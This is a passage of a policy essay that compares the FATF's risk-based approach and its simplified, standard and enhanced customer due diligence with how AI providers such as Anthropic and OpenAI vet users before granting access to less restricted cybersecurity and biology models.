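# The FATF risk-based approach and tiered due diligence as a model for graduated access to AI

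## What the FATF is and why AI access is compared with it

Banks must find out who their customers are before serving them, and they must check some customers more closely than others. The standards behind this duty come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. Companies that run artificial intelligence models have similarly begun to reserve their strongest or least restricted models for people and organizations they have checked. Writers on AI policy often borrow banking's vocabulary for this, especially "know your customer" (KYC), the everyday name for such checks. How much of banking's practice carries over to AI is less clear.

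### Money laundering and the FATF

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) defines money laundering as the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise their illegal origin. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Impacts of money laundering and terrorism financing* (2024) describes the usual three stages: placement, in which the money enters the financial system; layering, in which a series of transactions obscures its source; and integration, in which it returns to the criminal as apparently lawful wealth. Real cases often follow these stages less neatly. In UNODC's example, a drug dealer splits cash into small amounts, has "money mules" deposit it in their own bank accounts, and then moves it to a shell company as payment for services. Each deposit looks ordinary by itself, so a bank that examines only the transaction, and not who is behind it, will probably miss the scheme.

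Nobody knows how much money laundering there is. The usual figure, 2–5% of world GDP a year, goes back to a "consensus range" that the International Monetary Fund made public in 1998. UNODC (2011) pooled the existing studies and gave a best estimate of 2.7% for 2009, but warned that it should be treated with caution. This uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to copy the system, because without a reliable total it is hard to say how much crime the checks prevent.

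Terrorist financing, which the FATF took on later, differs from money laundering in that the money may come from a lawful business or a charity, and the harm lies in what it pays for. This is plausibly the closer parallel to AI, because a company selling access to a model has little reason to worry about where a subscriber's money came from but good reason to worry about how the subscriber will use the model.

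The G7 group of large economies created the FATF in 1989. It had 16 members then and concentrated on drug traffickers and organized crime, according to a speech by its then president, Marshall Billingslea (FATF, 2019). The FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990) set out the first 40 Recommendations, which dealt with national law, the role of the financial system and cooperation between countries. The FATF adopted the current set on 16 February 2012 and has revised it often since, for instance in 2018 to cover virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. In the most recent change, in June 2026, the FATF (2026) rewrote Recommendation 6, on terrorist sanctions, so that those sanctions do not block money and goods for humanitarian aid.

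The FATF currently has 40 members, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. Two are regional organizations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Through regional sister bodies, the FATF's standards reach more than 200 jurisdictions by its own count.

### From a standard to a bank's procedure

The FATF's governing text, *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), is not a treaty and is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, a 2015 note in an Oxford University Press database on international organizations, classes the previous version as soft law, meaning commitments that have no legal force but that states expect one another to keep.

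The standard has force because member countries commit to "endorse and fully implement" the Recommendations and to let other members inspect their compliance, and because the FATF publishes the results. It also publishes lists of countries whose defenses fall short. Countries outside the membership are affected too, and the Austrian Ministry of Finance speaks openly of political pressure on states with inadequate rules. But because legal and financial systems differ, the FATF (2012) expects countries to carry out the standard through measures "adapted to their particular circumstances".

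The binding rules come from national or European law. In the United States, the main law is the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress extended through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. According to Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, these laws require a financial institution to run a customer identification program, assess risks, examine higher-risk customers more closely, and identify the people who own or control a corporate customer. The institution must then continue to monitor its customers and report suspicious activity to the government.

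The American Bank Secrecy Act is older than the FATF, so regulation in the United States did not begin with the FATF's standard. According to Egan and Heim, the Act achieved little at first. Regulators did not enforce its reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

A newer example is the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027. Under it, a bank may use automated systems or AI in deciding whether to accept a customer, or how closely to check one, only with "meaningful human intervention". The customer can also demand an explanation and contest the result. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) sets out these rules and then shows the last step in putting an international standard into practice, where a bank's written policy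 is applied to a single customer. Screening software flags a customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list. A person, or in this experiment a language model, must then decide under that policy whether there is clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person.

### The risk-based approach

Recommendation 1 sets out the FATF's risk-based approach, which organizes all the other Recommendations. Countries should identify the risks they face and require financial institutions to do the same, along with certain other businesses and professions, such as casinos, lawyers and accountants. The strength of the checks should then match the level of risk.

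The alternative is to check every customer equally. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and 10,000 staff hours a year for checking them. Equal treatment gives each customer six minutes, which is more than a pensioner with a savings account needs and far too little for a trading company with owners in four countries. If the bank can identify the riskiest 2% and spends two hours on each, that uses 4,000 hours and still leaves nearly four minutes for each of the other 98,000 customers.

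A launderer who passes for the pensioner gets less scrutiny than under the uniform rule. The risk-based approach therefore works only if an institution can tell its customers apart accurately enough, and with little enough effort, that the time it saves on low-risk customers is worth more than the cases it misses among them. Based on this sorting, banks apply one of three levels of checks: simplified, standard or enhanced due diligence.

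For years the FATF's text was firmer about higher risks than about lower ones. Under the older wording, which the FATF's Caribbean sister body reproduces on its CFATF page *Recommendation 1*, countries should ensure that their systems adequately address higher risks. Where risks are lower, they "may decide to allow simplified measures". This gave banks an obvious reason to be overly strict, because they could be fined for letting in a criminal but usually lost only a customer if they turned away an honest person with thin paperwork.

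In February 2025 the FATF revised its standards after a consultation that drew more than 140 responses. Countries must now "allow and encourage" simplified measures where risk is lower, and institutions must consider varying their checks with the type and level of risk. The word "proportionate" replaced "commensurate" throughout, and is defined as a measure that "appropriately corresponds to the level of identified risk and effectively mitigates the risks". A light check on a low-risk customer can therefore be proportionate, but only if it reduces the risk.

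The FATF's stated motive for the amendment was financial inclusion, because about 1.4 billion people have no bank account. The amendment therefore also applies to the supervisors who examine banks. They must consider what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, so that they don't push the bank into overcompliance based on an incomplete view of those risks.

A smaller change in 2025 concerned customers who never appear in person. The FATF's notes had listed dealing with them as an example of potentially higher risk, but now do so only where the institution has not taken suitable steps to reduce the risk, such as a sound digital identity check. AI companies meet nearly all their customers online, so applying the older text literally to AI would have marked almost every customer as potentially high-risk and done little to distinguish between them.

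According to the FATF, its British presidency, which runs from July 2026 to June 2028, has made stronger implementation of the risk-based approach one of its priorities. This suggests that members think the new text has not yet been fully put into practice.

### Why AI providers screen customers

An AI provider can also prevent misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. These methods are hard to apply to dual-use work, where the same request can serve defense or attack depending on who makes it. A security tester probing a client's network and an intruder probing a victim's may ask a model for identical help. Refusing both would deprive the tester of a tool, but helping both would also help the intruder. If nothing in the request distinguishes them, the provider has to learn something about the person making it.

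The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that if developers restrict a capability to users they have vetted for identity and trustworthiness, those users can benefit from it while people who would abuse it have less access to it.

Filtering may be weaker in biology than in any other field. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) discuss AI tools that design proteins and predict their structure. They argue that keyword filters and output screening are "fundamentally ill-suited to biology", because nobody can yet reliably predict what a protein will do from its design, and a novel threat will not match a list of known ones. They propose three tiers of customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering practice. Their case against filters is stronger than their case for identity checks, since a real scientist at a real institution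 can still have bad intentions. Identity checks still reduce the number of potential abusers and make the remaining ones easier to trace.

### From renting computers to using models

The comparison with banking first caught on earlier in the AI supply chain, with the sale of computing power, or "compute". Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of compute, and many developers rent it from cloud companies. Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer rules in AI by October 2023, when two policy researchers, Egan and Heim, proposed a scheme for cloud companies. The US government would require them to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a frontier model (one capable enough to be dangerous).

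Egan and Heim set their starting threshold at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total compute use without looking at its data or code. A customer on course to exceed the threshold would have to supply much of what a company gives its bank: proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and identity details for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It would also state what the compute was for. The provider would then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose and report customers who matched a high-risk profile to the government. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs included unclear funding and a base in a country on the FATF's high-risk list.

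Egan and Heim also drew warnings from finance. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting their deposits to stay under the limit, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer might similarly split a training run across several cloud providers. Providers could detect this by sharing information, though US antitrust law may restrict how much competitors can share. Egan and Heim were also concerned about cost, citing an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They expected a far lighter burden in their own scheme because it would apply to only a handful of customers, each able to spend tens of millions of dollars on a single model.

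One of their arguments applies well to models. A government cannot recall a chip after export, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can likewise cut off an account, but it gives up that power if it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download.

The rest of the design is harder to transfer. Egan and Heim deliberately excluded the use of finished models, which is where AI companies now grade their customers. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, treats cloud companies checking AI developers and AI companies checking their users as separate proposals. A compute provider has a few very large customers and can measure how much compute they use, whereas a model provider may have millions of small customers, and a short exchange with a model can do more harm than a long one. In that respect a model provider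 is more like a high-street bank, and it has a greater need to sort its customers by risk.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explicitly extended the comparison with banks to model access. It describes how banks ask for government-issued identification, examine customers with ties to high-risk jurisdictions more closely, and sometimes review past transactions by hand. It suggests that AI developers could vet people who want a model with dual-use capabilities in a similar way. Work on compute also continued. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes checks on buyers of compute in a plan to halt dangerous training runs altogether, which is much more ambitious than controlling who can use a model.

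*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies the FATF's key word, "proportionate", to AI. It proposes "proportionate accessibility", under which access narrows as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. The lowest tier allows anonymous use, the middle tier requires users to register and identify themselves, and the highest is open only to vetted organizations for vetted purposes. The paper also warns against locking down systems that pose little risk, much as the FATF complains about overcompliance. But its tiers depend on the AI model, whereas a bank also varies its checks between customers who want the same account. A provider that graded only its models would still have to decide which applicants to trust with the strongest one.

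### The question of reasonable care

If a customer uses a powerful model to break into a hospital's network, a court may have to decide whether the provider took reasonable care in choosing who got access. Reasonable care is roughly what a sensible company in the provider's position would have taken, given how serious the harm could be and how hard it was to prevent. AI providers have only a short record of their own for a court to consider. For decades, banks have screened strangers for rare but serious misuse, so their practice may help to show which precautions are workable, what they cost and how they fail. The legal question behind the comparison is whether bank practice can also help to settle what an AI provider ought to have done.

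Selling access to an AI model does not in itself make a company subject to FATF rules. Countries implement the FATF Recommendations through laws that apply to financial institutions, the businesses and professions the FATF lists, and, since the amendments of 2018 and 2019, virtual asset firms. An AI company therefore does not breach FATF standards by skipping a step that every bank takes, and anyone who criticizes it for the omission has to explain why a careful AI company would have taken that step.

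## Simplified, standard and enhanced due diligence

The steps that banks take with every customer come mainly from the FATF's Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence (CDD), and its Interpretive Note. The FATF counts its Interpretive Notes as part of its Standards, so they are more than optional commentary. Recommendation 10 forbids anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names, which makes it stricter than the MAIAM proposal for AI, whose lowest tier is anonymous.

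### When a bank must check and what it must find out

Recommendation 10 requires a financial institution to carry out CDD when:

- it begins a business relationship, for instance by opening an account;
- a person with no such relationship makes an occasional transaction above USD/EUR 15,000, or a transfer that falls under Recommendation 16;
- it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, whatever the amount;
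- it doubts whether the identification data it already holds are true or adequate.

Recommendation 16 covers the information about the payer and payee that must accompany a payment. The FATF amended it in June 2025 and expects all countries to be ready for the changes by the end of 2030, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

A bank's software can detect a new account or a large transfer by itself. Suspicion and doubt depend more on what people notice, and either can require the bank to recheck a customer it accepted years ago. An institution that checked customers only when they signed up, however thoroughly, would therefore meet only part of the requirement.

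The institution must do four things. First, it must identify the customer by collecting details such as a name and date of birth, and verify them against reliable, independent documents or data that the customer could not easily have invented, such as a passport or an entry in an official register. Second, it must identify any beneficial owner behind the customer and take reasonable measures to verify who that is. Third, it must understand the purpose of the relationship. Fourth, it must monitor the relationship to check that transactions fit what it knows about the customer's business and risk, including, where necessary, the source of the money.

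These measures are more useful in combination. Suppose a florist tells its bank to expect takings of €20,000 a month, and €400,000 then arrives from a company abroad. The bank can recognise this as odd because it asked about the business beforehand. Asking would have achieved very little if the bank had never compared the answer with the account. Similarly, an AI provider would achieve very little by making applicants explain why they wanted a model if it never looked at how they used it.

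An institution that cannot complete the due diligence measures must refuse the account or transaction, or end the relationship, and consider filing a suspicious transaction report. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation also requires the institution to record its decision and reasons, even when it turns the customer away. Without such a record, it would be hard to judge later whether a refusal was fair or an acceptance was careful.

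### How risk changes the depth of the checks

An institution must apply all four measures to every customer, but how far it takes each one depends on the risk. A bank must know even a low-risk customer's name. Standard due diligence is the default, and the bank needs a reason to do less.

Governments can make narrow exceptions for products of proven low risk. Under the European Union's regulation, a supervisor may exempt electronic money from the checks on identity, ownership and purpose only if the payment instrument holds no more than €150 and the customer cannot reload it. The instrument must also have no link to a payment account, work only with its issuer or a network of sellers, and offer no way to turn the balance into cash or crypto-assets. The issuer must still monitor transactions well enough to detect suspicious ones.

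The depth of due diligence can also vary between measures for the same customer. The Interpretive Note states that a customer who poses a lower risk for identification does not automatically pose a lower risk for the other measures, especially transaction monitoring. An airline listed on a stock exchange is easy to identify because it publishes its accounts and its directors' names. But it makes payments in dozens of countries, and a corrupt manager could hide a bribe among them. The bank may therefore accept the airline's identity quickly and still examine its payments carefully.

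A refugee with a small account may present the reverse problem. Missing documents make the person hard to identify, but the payments need little attention if the account receives only a modest monthly wage. A single label such as "trusted" or "untrusted" would hide these differences. An AI provider could likewise be certain that an applicant is a real university but not know who in its laboratories will use the account.

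### Simplified due diligence

The Interpretive Note gives examples of potentially lower risk. The customer examples are financial institutions that follow FATF rules under supervision, companies whose stock exchange makes them disclose their ownership, and public bodies. The product examples include life insurance with low premiums, pension schemes that members cannot cash in early or use as collateral, and limited services designed to bring more people into the financial system. Risk may also be lower if credible sources find that a customer's country has effective controls or little corruption.

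In most of these examples, either someone else has already done part of the checking or the product is of little use to a criminal. For example, stock exchanges require listed companies to disclose their owners, and a pension that pays out only at retirement doesn't suit a criminal who wants the money back soon.

A bank that applies simplified checks may verify the customer's identity after opening the account, for instance once transactions pass a set amount. It may update the customer's details less often and watch transactions less closely. It may also infer the account's purpose from its type, for example by assuming that a basic salary account will be used to receive a salary.

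The European Union's regulation allows all of this, with limits. A bank that postpones verification must finish it within 60 days of the start of the relationship. Until then, it must manage the risk, for example by restricting the number, size or type of transactions. Banks must also check regularly that the grounds for simplified treatment still exist.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has drafted a minimum requirement for banks dealing with low-risk customers. Under AMLA's *Article 24 Minimum information to identify the purpose and intended nature* (2026), a bank would have to take steps to understand how the customer intends to use the product, though it could still infer this in obvious cases.

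Suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing rules out simplified checks. A bank applies these checks because it has judged the risk to be low, and it can no longer hold that view of a customer it suspects. Postponing verification would also let a suspect move money before the bank had confirmed their identity, and investigators might then receive only an unverified name. The EU regulation also rules out simplified checks for customers whose information looks false or inconsistent, and for those the bank suspects of evading sanctions.

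Closer checks, such as a sudden request for documents, may alert the suspect. If an institution reasonably believes they would, the Interpretive Note allows it to stop the checks and file a suspicious transaction report instead.

### Enhanced due diligence

The note's examples of potentially higher risk include customers who live abroad, or who use a distant bank for no clear reason. They also include businesses that handle a lot of cash, companies that exist to hold one person's assets, companies whose ownership structure seems more complicated than the business needs, and companies with nominee shareholders, who hold shares in their own name on someone else's behalf. Private banking for wealthy clients and payments from unknown third parties are further examples. A link to a country with weak controls, serious corruption or sanctions against it also raises the risk, and enhanced checks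 are compulsory for certain countries that the FATF lists.

Apart from such compulsory cases, a single factor does not determine whether a customer needs closer attention. A kebab shop takes a lot of cash, for example, but most kebab shops do not launder money. Banks usually weigh several factors together, often as a score, before they decide.

Under enhanced due diligence, the bank collects more information about the customer, the owners and the reasons for particular transactions. It may ask about the source of funds, meaning where the money in the business relationship comes from, and the source of wealth, meaning how the person became rich. A payslip may explain a deposit of €3,000 but not a fortune of €30 million. The bank may also monitor the account more closely and update its information more often.

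Two of the measures on the FATF's list involve someone other than the employee handling the customer. The bank can require a senior manager to approve the relationship, which moves responsibility for the decision away from an employee who may mainly want the customer's fees. It can also require the first payment to come from an account in the customer's own name at another bank with similar standards. This gives it some assurance that the other bank has checked the customer, although it will repeat the other bank's mistake if that bank was fooled.

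Recommendation 12 covers politically exposed persons (PEPs), people who hold or have held prominent public positions, such as ministers, senior judges and generals. If the position is in a foreign country, the bank must always obtain senior management approval, take reasonable measures to establish the source of the person's wealth and funds, and monitor the relationship more closely. For domestic PEPs and senior figures in international organizations, these steps are compulsory only if the relationship is higher-risk. The requirements also apply to family members and close associates, since a minister who takes bribes may well have them paid to a spouse or business partner.

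The rule responds to the opportunities for corruption that come with public office, without presuming that any particular politician is corrupt. An AI provider could defend a similar rule for roles that give someone unusual means to cause harm, such as working with dangerous pathogens, without claiming to know anyone's intentions. The provider would have to be careful, though, because people in these roles may also have the best reasons to use the model.

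### One software company at three levels

A hypothetical company with eight employees sells booking software to dental practices. Its two founders, who own half each, apply for a business account in an EU country, and one of them submits the application.

On these facts, the bank would probably start with standard due diligence. It might use simplified checks if the company wanted only a basic account for domestic subscriptions and salaries, and if the bank's risk assessment showed that small local companies with visible owners rarely caused trouble. It would have good reason to apply enhanced checks if a foreign holding company owned 60% of the business through a nominee and the founders expected large payments from companies with no obvious interest in dental software.

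The table shows what the bank might ask for in each case. The time limits and most of the standard items come from the European Union's regulation. The additional documents are examples of how a bank could meet the regulation's broader requirements.

| | Simplified | Standard | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The company** | Recent extract from the company register | Register extract, registered office and main place of business, names of legal representatives, tax number where available | Standard documents, plus recent accounts and a register extract for the foreign holding company |
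| **The people** | Founders' names and dates of birth, with verification within 60 days | Passports or secure electronic identification before the account is usable, and proof that the applicant may act for the company | Standard documents, plus an ownership chart, the nominee agreement and identification for the person behind the holding company |
| **Purpose and money** | Largely inferred from the type of account | Description of the business, expected turnover, and where money will come from and go | Contracts with the main payers, the investment agreement, and tax returns or a sale contract showing how the investor became wealthy |
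| **Approval** | Ordinary staff | Ordinary staff | A senior manager, if the bank chooses this measure |
| **Updates** | At least every five years | At least every five years | At least every year |

At every level, the bank also checks the company and its owners against sanctions lists and finds out whether any owner is a politically exposed person. It may update a low-risk customer's file less often than its other files, but must do so at least every five years, the same limit that applies to standard customers.

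Nearly all these documents concern who owns the company and where its money comes from. They would help an AI provider confirm that the company exists and that someone can be held responsible for the account. They would show little about whether the company employs a competent security tester, or whether a hospital has given that tester permission to probe its network. An AI provider that copied the bank's list could therefore lack the information most relevant to dual-use work, even with a thorough file on the customer.

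### Tiered accounts

Some countries let customers open a restricted account with very little identification. CGAP, a partnership based at the World Bank that promotes access to finance, describes these tiered accounts in *Seizing the Moment*. The most basic account is for lower-risk customers and has limits on its balance and on the number and value of transactions. The bank raises these limits or offers more services as customers provide better evidence of who they are.

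The cap limits the harm done when a bank accepts a criminal by mistake. Suppose a basic account can receive €500 a month. A criminal who wanted to pass €1 million through such accounts in a year would need about 167 of them, and the bank would have to believe that each belonged to a different, ordinary customer. Recruiting that many money mules is expensive, and the bank may notice the pattern. But if one person can easily open 167 accounts under invented names, the cap provides very little protection. The bank therefore needs a way to recognize repeat applicants even in its lowest tier.

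Tiered accounts address a lack of documents, which according to CGAP has been among the five most common reasons for financial exclusion worldwide for more than a decade. The FATF made the risk-based approach mandatory in 2012 partly because its earlier, more uniform rules had excluded people from financial services.

CGAP objects that many customers never leave the lowest tier because they have no better documents to offer, and that they barely use accounts that can do so little. CGAP gives no figures for how many people this affects, so the size of the problem is unclear. The explanation is plausible, however, because people who cannot get stronger identification cannot qualify for a tier that requires it. CGAP suggests that digital identity systems, or arrangements that let institutions share the work of checking customers, could help these people move up.

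The FATF has since changed its definition of financial inclusion to cover "both access to and active use of" suitable services, as CGAP's *Revised FATF guidance on inclusion finalized* reports. A government can therefore no longer show that its rules are proportionate by counting basic accounts alone. It should also consider whether people use the accounts.

In a Singapore case from the FATF's 2025 guidance on financial inclusion, the cap serves a different purpose, which is to give higher-risk people access to basic banking. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, works with retail banks to offer Limited Purpose Banking Accounts to such people, including those with convictions for serious financial crimes. The banks monitor these accounts more closely than usual. They must also document their risk assessments and provide a clear way to review a rejection or closure.

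Tiered schemes typically limit an account because the bank knows little about the customer. In Singapore, a bank may limit the account of someone it has fully identified because other information about them is worrying, and another identity document would do little to change its view. A small account can therefore come with light or intensive checks, depending on why the bank is worried. An AI provider may also have applicants whose identity is certain but whose record is troubling. It could offer them restricted service with close monitoring, as in Singapore, instead of refusing them.

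The cap itself is harder to copy. It works in banking because a launderer usually needs to move a lot of money, whereas a person who wants dangerous technical help from a model may need only one good answer. A limit of fifty questions a day would make mass misuse slower and more expensive, but it would not stop that person. To make a low tier safe for strangers, an AI provider would have to limit what the model could do for them as well as how often they could use it.

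Postponing verification carries a similar danger. A bank can open an account and block payments until it has finished its checks. An AI provider could likewise let applicants register, or use a restricted model, while it checks their identity. But if it grants them full access before verifying them, it cannot take back the answers it has already given.

### How EU and US law fix the levels

The European Union's regulation turns the FATF's general levels into detailed duties. It lowers the usual threshold for occasional transactions to €10,000, and for transfers of funds to €1,000, counting linked payments together so that customers cannot avoid a check by splitting them. It also requires due diligence in a case missing from the FATF's list, when the bank doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or has authority to act for the customer. AI providers face the same problem when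 someone uses a stolen or borrowed login.

The regulation dates from 2024, before the FATF's 2025 amendment in favor of simplified measures, and its wording reflects the older approach. A bank that finds higher risk must apply enhanced checks, but one that finds lower risk "may" apply simplified ones. A bank must also take additional measures for a client it judges higher-risk if it manages at least €5 million for that person through personalized services and the client has total assets of at least €50 million, excluding a private residence. These measures include asking more about the source of funds and preventing conflicts of interest between the client and the bank's staff.

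Banks may hire outside firms for much of their due diligence, but they remain fully liable for what those firms do. They generally cannot outsource decisions about a customer's risk profile or whether to accept the customer. The same division makes sense for an AI provider, because a specialist may be better at spotting a forged passport but has no particular reason to know how dangerous the model is or which applicants should have access to it.

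The regulation leaves AMLA to specify exactly what information each level requires. AMLA published draft regulatory technical standards (RTS) in February 2026 in its *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). Such standards become binding once the European Commission adopts them. The draft revises a text that the European Banking Authority published in October 2025, according to AMLA's *Consultation draft RTS customer due diligence* (2026). AMLA planned to send its final version to the Commission in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*.

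The new requirements apply to new customers from July 2027. AMLA does not expect banks to have updated every existing customer's file by then, and Mondaq reports that they should start with high-risk customers. An AI provider that tightened its rules after releasing a stronger model would have a similar backlog of existing customers and could also start with the high-risk ones.

American rules have no general equivalent of the EU's separate lists for simplified and enhanced checks. They set certain minimum steps and give each institution more freedom to decide, through its own risk-based procedures, how much further to check. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, recently relaxed one of the minimum steps. Under its 2016 CDD rule, a bank had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened a new account. If the dental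 software company had a current account and wanted a savings account, the bank had to repeat the procedure.

In February 2026, FinCEN limited a bank's duty to identify and verify a company's owners to three situations, as Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) describes. The bank must do so when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast reasonable doubt on the ownership information, and whenever the bank's own risk-based procedures require it. This brings the American rule closer to Recommendation 10, which requires the check at the start of a relationship and when doubts arise later, but not for every new product.

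FinCEN presented the change as deregulation consistent with a risk-based system, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*. Repeating an identical check probably adds little, but the relief makes the bank more dependent on noticing when an old answer is no longer true. FinCEN is also legally required to revise the 2016 rule itself, so the requirements may change again.

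A broader American proposal, published in the Federal Register in April 2026, would require institutions to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones (Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN proposes reforms to AML/CFT program requirements*). Banks, securities brokers and several other kinds of firm would still have to carry out ongoing due diligence. In June, FinCEN and four other regulators proposed extending one of banking's basic duties, a customer identification program, to issuers of stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar (FinCEN, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

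The EU and American systems would judge the same lapse somewhat differently. An EU bank that takes more than 60 days to verify a low-risk customer has missed a legal deadline, whatever its reasons. The American proposal would require an institution's procedures to be "reasonably designed" in light of its own risk assessment, so more would depend on whether it had understood its risks and acted accordingly. A court deciding whether an AI provider took reasonable care would face a question closer to the American one, because there is no settled deadline for verifying users.

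## How AI companies grade access to their models

AI companies have mostly devised their own levels of checks, and they revised them several times during 2026. Their largest programs cover cybersecurity, and smaller ones cover biology. An applicant who passes usually gets a model that refuses fewer requests, which may be the same model or a different one. In September 2026, Anthropic began selling one model under two names, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, only to people and organizations it has vetted.

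Fable 5.1 will search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, but it will not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic redirects requests for exploits to its less capable Opus models, along with requests for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with the owner's permission.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began by choosing which firms could use its unreleased Mythos model to prepare their defenses, as Nolan reported on 7 April in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). This program, Project Glasswing, started with roughly 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

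A successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank assesses how likely a customer is to misuse an account, whereas Anthropic mainly considered whose defenses mattered most. It also required each new partner to meet its security requirements before getting access.

Invitations work for a few hundred large organizations whose identity is hardly in doubt, but not for the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced tools. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, so leaving out a competent defender could leave other serious flaws undiscovered.

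In August, Anthropic opened a second route to Mythos 5, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company reasoned that the risk is greatest when users can prompt a model directly and try to steer it, so it let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. The product returns a list of flaws and suggested patches, and customers cannot use it to request an exploit. This resembles the FATF's examples of lower-risk products, such as a pension that pays out only at retirement, because limits built into the product reduce the need to vet the customer. A list of flaws in widely used software could still help an attacker.

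### OpenAI's business and identity checks

OpenAI's most general check applies to customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. By August 2025, the company was asking for government identification before granting access to its advanced models. That month, Mike L (2025) complained about the process on OpenAI's user forum in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*.

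OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current process as a business check and an identity check, and a customer may need either or both. For the business check, an organization gives its legal name, address and activities or intended use. If asked, it also gives a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". For the identity check, a person photographs an original government document and may have to take a selfie.

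OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization and may block those who try to verify more. Banks that offer basic accounts likewise need to recognize repeat applicants. Passing the checks doesn't guarantee access, because some models and programs require a separate review.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

Daybreak is OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and its Blue and Red access tiers belong to the company's Trusted Access for Cyber program. Applicants describe their organization, its security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI then decides whether to approve them, considering their identity, the risks, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". As with Glasswing, that last factor is about how useful the customer is to others. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval.

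Daybreak Blue is for work such as analyzing malware, reviewing code and responding to incidents. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. It also reduces refusals on those newer models and gives access to a specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organizations can apply for Red.

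The most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red. The organization must also complete a security setup that OpenAI verifies, and can connect only from approved network addresses.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and the user then has to select it for a request. The usual safeguards therefore apply when an approved tester does ordinary office work. Some blocks remain even under Red, and customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

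Individuals must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a hardware security key, a small physical device used to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the last two are separate because the identity check links a real person to the account once, while the key protects the account at each later login.

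Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply with the hardware-key rule. If someone later disables the required security settings, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the person must repeat the identity check and reapply.

According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and relies on them alongside its other safeguards.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

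Anthropic's program for security professionals had a single level until October 2026 and now has three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them in much more detail than OpenAI gives for Daybreak.

Defense Access covers defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. An organization must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replaces its software's digital keys at least every seven days. These rules become stricter on 15 December 2026. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days and sets no default limit on an organization's approved users.

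Red Team Access adds penetration testing and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 people, all from the team named in the application. They must attest to further controls, including background checks and company-controlled devices. The required evidence depends on the applicant:

- An in-house testing team needs proof of its employer's security program, such as a recognized certificate, and evidence of its own skill, such as professional qualifications or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.
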